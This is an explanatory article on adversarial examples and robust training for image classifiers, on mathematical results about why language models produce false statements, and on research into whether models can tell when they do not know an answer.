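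Another explanation is that networks have seen too few examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and co-authors that, in a simple statistical model, learning to classify robustly takes many more examples than ordinary classification does, and that the number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. More data does help in practice. The best robust networks for CIFAR-10 add hundreds of millions of artificial pictures to the 50,000 in the training set. But the gains level off well short of perfect accuracy, so more data cannot be the whole answer either.

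### Patterns that people cannot see

Both of these explanations treat adversarial examples as a defect in what the network has learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the network has learned something true. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, not just features people recognize, such as ears and tails. If a faint texture is slightly more common in cat photographs, the network will use it, even if no person can see it.

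They define this for two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the picture $x$, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it still agrees, on average, after an attacker has chosen the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

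$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter a picture so that the feature indicates the wrong class.

In one experiment, they trained a new network on pictures whose labels all looked wrong. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". The new network still reached good accuracy on unaltered photographs with correct labels, which it could not have done if the alterations had been meaningless.

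In another experiment, the training pictures were rebuilt to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. When the pictures were rebuilt with the features of an ordinary network instead, the trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the data, not only from the training method.

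On this account, one altered picture can fool several networks because they have learned the same faint patterns from similar data. The account led WIRED to reconsider its own vocabulary in 2019, in an article summarised in SoS-VO's *Artificial Intelligence May Not 'Hallucinate' After All*. Louise Matsakis wrote that fooled algorithms are "not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't", a line MIT News reprinted. This is a plausible explanation of the error, but a network that labels a cat as a dog because of a faint dog-like texture is still wrong.

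Critics soon found adversarial examples that this explanation does not cover. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that exploit quirks of a particular network. They did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept in their paper that such examples exist. They claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause, and that the problem will persist as long as training lets networks use those features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates alterations that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

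Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the wrong-label experiment. Altering a dog picture towards "cat" might add a trace of ordinary, visible cat features, and the new network might learn from those. Goh calculated that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 points of the network's 88% accuracy. Because this is a lower bound, it leaves open how much of the rest comes from patterns that people can't see.

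Researchers also disagree about what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small fragments of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than alien textures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a harder test. If the patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to build good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that they are not real features.

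The experiment with the wrong labels is still hard to explain away, and no rival theory predicted its result. Most likely, predictive but fragile patterns cause a large part of the problem, quirks of individual networks cause some of the rest, and both are easy to exploit because small changes to an image add up.

### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training permits fragile patterns, a natural remedy is to penalise them. Adversarial training does this by attacking the network while it learns. In symbols, it looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

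$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the change $\delta$ to each training picture that gives the largest penalty $L$ without moving any number in the picture by more than $\epsilon$. In the outer minimization, the defender adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this worst-case penalty, averaged over the training set. The two steps alternate throughout training because each adjustment to the network changes which alterations increase the penalty most.

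Finding the exact worst-case change to an image is impractical, so the software approximates it with a short search. Goodfellow and his colleagues used a single-step search, and training on the resulting images cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network was wrong, it was still 81% confident on average. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, as would be expected if random changes tend to cancel out.

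Later versions search more thoroughly and need more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step search multiplies the computation for each round of training by nine. They tested the method's limits by training hundreds of networks of different sizes on artificial pictures of varying number and quality. Their best network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under attack. The trend they fitted levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance this way would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

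Some of the remaining errors came from faulty test pictures. The best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test pictures, and three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, tried to classify them. They judged that 727 no longer matched their original labels. Of these, 39% had come to look like something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that people's accuracy would also be about 90% if they got all the other test pictures right. Without the 727 spoiled pictures, people would score 96% and the network 79%. Three team members are a small sample, but the result suggests that part of the gap between networks and people comes from the test.

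An attack can make an ordinary network classify an image as a dog when people see no dog in it, but fooling a robust network sometimes requires changing the image until people would call it a dog too.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better attack may still succeed, and training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. A certified defence includes a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label. One method limits how fast the network's scores can change as the picture changes. If each unit of change can shrink the gap between the two highest scores by at most 2, a picture with a gap of 1 will keep its label under any change smaller than 0.5. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the predictions. A small change to the picture barely alters the range of noisy copies,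 so it can shift the average only by a limited amount.

Both methods reduce ordinary accuracy, because gentle slopes and added noise make it harder to tell similar things apart. The guarantees also tend to cover small changes. *LipShiFT* (2025), a certified version of the Transformer for images, reports tests for changes with a total length of 36/255, or about 0.14. The usual CIFAR-10 test allows each of the 3,072 numbers in an image to change by up to 8/255. If they all change by that much, the total length is about 1.74, some 12 times as large. Even at the smaller size, LipShiFT did not match the best certified networks of an older design.

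### How far robust accuracy lies below ordinary accuracy

The standard benchmark for this work is RobustBench, which runs the same four automated attacks on every network. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under all four attacks. The measured figure is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could lower it. Salvatore and his co-authors tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered pictures and a robust accuracy of zero.

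In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained entries on the scoreboard with ordinary classifiers. CIFAR-100 has pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, divided into 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test | Largest change to any number | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
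|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is 18 points below the same network's accuracy on unaltered pictures and 24 points below the best ordinary network's. On ImageNet the gaps are 17 and 29 points, even though the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much as on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy has improved since 2018, when the best method in the obfuscated-gradients study kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under nearly the same limit. But the newest network on the scoreboard dates from 2024, so these records had stood for well over a year.

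Part of the accuracy gap on unaltered pictures arises because robust networks often use older designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the test. If fragile patterns help to predict the label, as Ilyas and his co-authors argue, a loss like this is expected because a network that ignores them has less information to use. Some theorists consider the trade-off unavoidable, while others think that better training could remove it. On CIFAR-10, the network that came closest to the best ordinary accuracy combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one and fell 4.27 points short.

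Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. The most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture and the robust one on about 25%, the ordinary network still makes fewer mistakes overall as long as attackers have altered less than about 7% of the pictures. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for a photo library but not for a car that has to recognise stop signs, where a single successful attack could kill someone.

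## Why does learning to predict text produce false statements, and is that unavoidable?

Adversarial training helps a classifier handle inputs that someone has altered, but a language model can invent a birthday in reply to an ordinary question. Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated model would generate falsehoods even if every statement in its training data were true, so errors in the training text are not the only possible cause. The rate of falsehoods depends on how many facts appear in the data only once.

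### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, but if the same model writes whole posts of this kind, nearly all of them will be false. Facts like this are arbitrary, meaning no rule connects them to anything else in the data. The inequality 572 < 120523 is systematic, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers. The proof gives no reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

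We can estimate how often new text will contain arbitrary facts missing from the training data by counting the facts that appear only once in that data. Suppose the data consists of ten birthday notices. Four give Ana's birthday, three give Ben's, and Cleo, Dev and Eve have one each. If we remove one notice at random and treat it as the next to arrive, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine lack its fact, because only the notices for Cleo, Dev and Eve have no duplicate. So about 30% of future notices should contain facts that are not in the data. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and Vempala use the term "monofact rate" for the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of notices.

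Calibration leads a model to make false statements about these missing facts. Calibration here applies to whole statements rather than tokens, and it means that the statements a model generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. If 30% of future notices will be new, at least about 30% of a calibrated model's output must be notices that its training data lacks. The data doesn't show which of these are true, and each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so almost all of that 30% will be false.

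The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate, and $\text{Mis}$ measures how far the model is from calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of true and false statements of the kind in question, and $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 of a percentage point. The term before it is tiny for statements about lunches, because there are so many combinations of people, dishes and restaurants. For statements about birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which is large enough to make the guarantee useless.

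In Kalai and Vempala's simple setting, each document contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and the model writes without a prompt. The most important assumption is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch in the same place every day, and Kalai and Vempala expect a model to hallucinate less about such people because it can learn their habits.

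The bound differs from one type of fact to another. If half of all lunch posts appear only once, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches should be false. References to published papers rarely appear only once, because even an uncited paper is usually listed on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. The proof therefore doesn't explain why models invent references, which they are notorious for doing. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a 2026 paper that builds on their framework, points out that simple counts in the training data could be used to estimate a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate.

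Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) studied the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. They kept the assumptions that falsehoods far outnumber facts and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training data grows, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava proved that more data alone does not solve it as long as the model keeps innovating.

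Their result is less surprising than it sounds, because the framework defines truth only by the source of the text. If the training data is a sample of Wikipedia, any statement that is not in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct conclusion drawn from two of its articles.

### Writing an answer and judging one

In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can output "I don't know". Eight months later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in which they say hallucinations limit the models' reliability.

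They compare writing an answer with judging one. In the judging task, half of the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and a program has to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise rejects it. A model that writes well ought to judge well, so bad judgement implies bad writing:

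$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

On the left, $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own responses that are false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, short for "Is it valid?", is the share of items it misjudges. For a question $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and $E_c$ is the set of plausible errors. The fraction uses the largest $V_c$ and the smallest $E_c$ of any question, and the threshold is one divided by the number of errors in that smallest $E_c$. $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold, as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above it and the share of the training distribution that does.

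The proof is easiest to follow without prompts. A judge can make a mistake by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid response. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$, so it must produce those errors at least as often as they turn up among randomly picked errors. The valid responses that the judge rejects make up some share of the training text, and the share of the model's output that falls below the threshold is the same to within $\delta$. Valid responses can make up very little of that output, at most $|V|/|E|$, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Errors must make up the rest. Adding the bounds for the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality, which has a factor of 2 because valid responses and errors each make up half of the test.

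Suppose a model has learned the birthdays needed to answer 80% of the questions it receives and has no information about the others. Every answer in its training text is a date. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. When the model lacks the information, it can either spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates or abstain.

| Term | If the model guesses | If the model abstains |
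|---|---|---|
| Items misjudged, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ | 10% | 10% |
| Valid responses over errors, 2/364 | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Miscalibration, $\delta$ | 0% | 20% |
| Lower bound on false responses | 19.45% | below zero |
| Actual share of false responses | 19.95% | 0% |

Both versions are equally bad at telling true answers from false ones. For the unfamiliar fifth of the questions, they reject the right date along with the wrong ones, so they misclassify half of those items. The guessing model is perfectly calibrated, but nearly a fifth of its answers are false. The abstaining model makes no errors, but it answers "I don't know" to 20% of the questions. Because that answer never appears in its training text, it counts as miscalibration in the formula.

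Pretraining discourages that gap. If a model puts too much or too little of its output above the threshold, multiplying all the probabilities above it by a single factor and rescaling the total to one would lower the average training penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment will therefore tend to end up with a small $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to errors for this reason, and not because models generate text one token at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts is equivalent to one over successive tokens, so generating text token by token makes no difference to the statistics, although it may matter for what a particular network can compute. This counts against the common explanation that models make errors because, having begun "Adam Kalai was born on", they have to finish the sentence somehow.

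They then recover the link to facts seen once, this time with a guarantee that works for birthdays. In their model each question has one correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

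$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.9% with a billion. This bound is nearly as high as it could be, because the researchers also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate would be no more than about 20% with a billion examples.

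These percentages weight questions by how often they appear in the training data, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than the birthday of someone known only from an obituary. People who mostly ask about obscure subjects will probably see a higher error rate. Kalai and colleagues also expect more errors when real questions differ from those in the training data.

### Errors with other causes

Some models make errors however much text they train on. A trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model gives "her" the same probability of coming next in each. If that probability is 70%, the model will be wrong in 30% of the sentences about a woman and 70% of those about a man. The average error rate is 50%, and no other split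 would lower it.

Kalai and colleagues have a version of their theorem for such cases, in which there are $C$ choices, exactly one is right, and the model cannot abstain:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest misjudging rate any model of the given design could reach. For the trigram model, $C$ is 2 and $\text{opt}$ is one half, so the bound is also one half. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3's difficulty counting letters in this category, since a related model that spelled out the word counted correctly.

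Other questions are too hard to compute. A user might paste in an encrypted message and ask for the original. The message determines the answer, but if the encryption is sound, no practical algorithm can find it, however much data the model has seen. The best response is "I don't know." Models can also err on questions unlike anything in their training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Pretrained models also copy falsehoods from their training data. Kalai and colleagues leave these falsehoods out of their mathematics, but their bounds hold even for perfect data, and they expect real data to lead to more errors.

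### A test with controlled data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction about facts seen once. Counting every fact in a web-sized collection of text is hard, so they made training sets in which they controlled how often facts were repeated.

They began with a bigram model, which predicts each item from the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and had it generate another 10,000. By changing how often records were repeated, they raised the monofact rate from 0% to 100%, and the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with a lower bound that subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, because miscalibration also rose.

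Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four small Transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies with monofact rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. The models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once. With the rate held at about 28%, they then deliberately made the smaller T5 model overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Its hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about level, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8–10%.

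The direction of these results fits the theory, but the support is modest. With the size of the training set fixed, more repetition also means fewer different facts to learn, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of a fact appearing only once. The models are small and the facts are formulaic. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start producing the repeated facts where they don't belong. The published paper names Kalai and Vempala as its two reviewers. Their review should have ensured that the experiments represent the theory correctly, though reviewers without a stake in the theory would have been more independent.

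### A truth that contradicts every model

None of this makes hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their proof that way. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) do claim inevitability in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, but with a different argument that uses no statistics.

They define a truth function $f$, which assigns exactly one correct output to every input. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from that of $f$. This definition covers much more than confident, unsupported outputs. The model's confidence doesn't matter, one wrong output among infinitely many inputs is enough, and "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output.

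The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a given class, with a separate row for each stage of training, and list all possible questions as columns. Then go down the diagonal and make the true answer to each question different from the answer of the model in the matching row. In this invented example, the truth is always one more than the number on the diagonal:

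| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **7** | 5 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 6 | **1** | 3 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | **0** |
| Truth | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

If the table continues forever, it includes every model in the class, so every model is wrong at least once. Each model is wrong infinitely often if the true answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that row. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on Question 2 and every question after it. The result applies to any list of models that a program could produce, which includes all existing language models, whatever their design or training data. It also means that no model can remove all of its own hallucinations by checking its work.

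The proof is correct, but it does not easily support the conclusion about the real world. Xu and colleagues start with the models and then construct a truth function that disagrees with them. Any one computable truth function is itself a program, so there is a program that gets everything right for it. But no single training procedure can succeed for every possible truth function. Xu and colleagues apply this result to the real world by arguing that their formal world is part of it, but there is no reason to think that birthdays or medical facts follow a function constructed to disagree with language models.

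The argument matters more in practice for problems that take a long time to solve. Existing models have only a limited amount of computation for an input of a given length, and some tasks need more, such as listing all of the more than a billion 30-letter strings that a two-letter alphabet allows. Xu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that a model learns only from examples of inputs and outputs, so they exempt models that receive information about the truth by other means, such as a database or a calculator.

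### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They allow each question a set of acceptable outputs, so a model can correctly respond to an unanswerable question by explaining that nobody can settle it. They still find a single assignment of acceptable outputs to questions for which every computable model is wrong infinitely often.

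Suzuki and colleagues then ask how likely those errors are. Suppose that users ask Question 0 half of the time, Question 1 a quarter of the time, Question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from Question 20 onwards makes mistakes on infinitely many inputs, but users will run into one only about once in a million questions. The researchers prove that, with suitable algorithms and enough good data, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero if the designers know something in advance about how long the inputs tend to be. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the algorithm or the data, not a theoretical limit on what can be computed.

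That seems right as an objection to Xu and colleagues, but "enough" data may be an impossible amount. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it cannot rely on a model inferring an answer from related ones. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that the training data and the real world have the same distribution, although Suzuki and colleagues set it aside as a case in which the two differ. The theorem requires only that the sample be incomplete, and a sample of arbitrary facts is incomplete as long as some of them still appear only once.

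### What "I don't know" changes

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing an easily built system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "What is 3 + 8?", and it responds "I don't know" to everything else.

The machine does not refute Xu and colleagues, because their definition counts every "I don't know" given in place of the one correct output as a hallucination, so by that definition the machine hallucinates almost constantly. The two sides define hallucination differently. Elsewhere in their paper, Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once it answers a question outside its training data, some possible truth would make the answer wrong. But that possible truth need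 not be the actual one.

The machine is also consistent with the statistical bounds, which limit only models whose output matches the distribution of their training text. A machine that answers almost everything with "I don't know" is far from matching that distribution, so its $\delta$ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. Post-training can sacrifice calibration in this sense, and they attribute the hallucination that remains afterward mainly to tests that reward guessing.

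A machine that abstains nearly all the time isn't much use, though. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions a system can answer if it may abstain but must never give a wrong answer. The questions are all yes-or-no, and a hallucination is an incorrect "yes" or "no".

In a formal theory of arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof, and some have neither. A program can search for a proof and a disproof at the same time and will eventually find whichever exists, but if neither exists, it searches forever. To abstain, it has to stop searching. No program can stop on every statement and still answer correctly whenever a proof or disproof exists, so a system that always either answers or abstains, and never errs, must abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

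So in Imamura's setting, a model that must always answer will inevitably make errors, and abstaining lets it avoid them only by leaving some questions unanswered. This limit applies only to domains that are rich enough. It doesn't apply to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can settle every statement in it. Xu and colleagues still list Presburger arithmetic as prone to hallucination because that algorithm can take an enormous amount of time, which Imamura's result ignores. Imamura also points out that his theorem is about the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. It doesn't explain why models get birthdays wrong, since those are easy to look up.

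### Correctness against breadth

The theory of generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024, has a similar trade-off. In this theory, a language is an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a collection that the algorithm is given in advance, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all of its outputs belong to the language. This literature calls an output outside the language a hallucination.

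For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers and each language consists of the multiples of one number. After seeing 12, 24 and 36, the algorithm can safely output 48, because every multiple of 12 belongs to every language that fits those examples. If the secret number is 3, outputting only multiples of 12 leaves out valid numbers such as 15 and 21, but outputting 15 would be an error if the secret number is 4. In this collection, the examples eventually identify the number, but mathematicians showed decades ago that an algorithm often can't identify the language from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still generate correctly, after finitely many errors, for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

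An algorithm can achieve this by generating only a small share of the language. For some collections, the strings that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method produces make up a vanishing share. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that covers at least half of the language for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may reveal the other half, and revealed strings no longer count. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Avoiding invalid outputs is trivial on its own, and so is covering the full range. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) notes that a program that can output every possible string has complete breadth, and a program that repeats its training examples avoids hallucinations.

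Real models never stop making errors, so Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied algorithms that may go on making them forever at a limited rate. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to step $t$ at which the output is wrong, an algorithm meets the rate $\beta$ when

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} \frac{|W_t|}{t} \leq \beta$$

In other words, the long-run share of wrong steps must be at most $\beta$. Even a rate of zero allows infinitely many errors. For example, an algorithm that is wrong only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making mistakes, but their share of all steps approaches zero.

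Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections are impossible with finitely many errors but possible with infinitely many at rate zero. For every rate above zero, an algorithm can handle some collection at that rate but not at any lower one. For one collection, however, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All of these gains involve uncountable collections. Computer programs can be numbered, so the languages they can recognise form a countable collection, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that countable collections need only finitely many errors. The gains therefore have little bearing on whether practical systems have to hallucinate.

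Allowing an algorithm more errors does not always increase its breadth, the share of the language it covers. The effect depends on the collection of languages. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can make only finitely many errors but covers a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination would let it cover more. They also show that for every breadth up to one half and every error rate above zero, some collection requires at least that error rate and allows no more than that breadth.

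They also show that a low error rate can be misleading. An algorithm that outputs the same correct string 99 times for each new false one errs at only 1% of steps, but nearly all of the different strings it produces are false. Banning repetition prevents this, and the results about rates and breadth still hold with the ban.

Tolerating errors does help in one setting. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) ranks strings by importance and requires the algorithm to produce the preferred ones in good time. It gives strong impossibility results for algorithms that must eventually stop making errors, but an algorithm that keeps hallucinating at a low rate can achieve meaningful breadth on time. This setting is closer to that of a chatbot, which must respond without waiting for more examples. Unlike these algorithms, which must output a string at every step, a chatbot can decline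 to answer. To decide well when to decline, it needs some internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong.

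## Can a model tell when it does not know?

Language models carry signals that help separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Researchers in this area usually say a model "knows" a fact if it gives the right answer when asked, which describes its output and implies no awareness. Much of the work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models with up to 52 billion parameters.

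### Asking a model to judge its own answers

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model was well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples did not help.

For open questions, which have no options to choose from, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability it gave to "true" as a confidence score. Without worked examples, the score was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. On short questions, the model also did better when it saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. Every model was better at judging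 answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones.

They then tried to predict success before the model had answered at all. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers and trained an extra output of the network to predict the share that were right. The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the largest model:

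| Kind of question | Predictor trained on trivia only | Predictor trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor trained on trivia still ranked other kinds of question better than chance, but its percentages were badly off, mostly too low. Training it on four kinds of question made it overconfident about the word problems, which were not among the four.

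A score like this might measure only how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that part of the score, perhaps a small part, is specific to the model.

### A circuit for familiar names

Later researchers looked for the signal inside the network. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, rewrites that list as a sum of a few "directions" from a large dictionary, and people can often name what activates a direction. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They classified basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at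 least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

In all four categories, one direction was active almost exclusively on known names and another almost exclusively on unknown names. The second was active on the made-up player "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the model's internal state as it ran. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, although on average this reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers had found both directions in the pretrained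 model, before it was trained as an assistant, so post-training apparently taught the model to abstain by using a signal it already had.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A circuit, meaning a group of connected internal features, pushes the model to reply that it has too little information, whatever the question, unless features for familiar names suppress the circuit. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name activates those features, but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

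The same thing can happen without intervention when the name is familiar but the facts are missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This is good evidence that the features helped cause the error. The error also shows a flaw in the signal, which tracks whether the model has information about the person rather than whether it has the fact in question. Kalai's invented birthdays may have a similar cause, since his name appears on many papers that don't give his date of birth, but a different model produced them.

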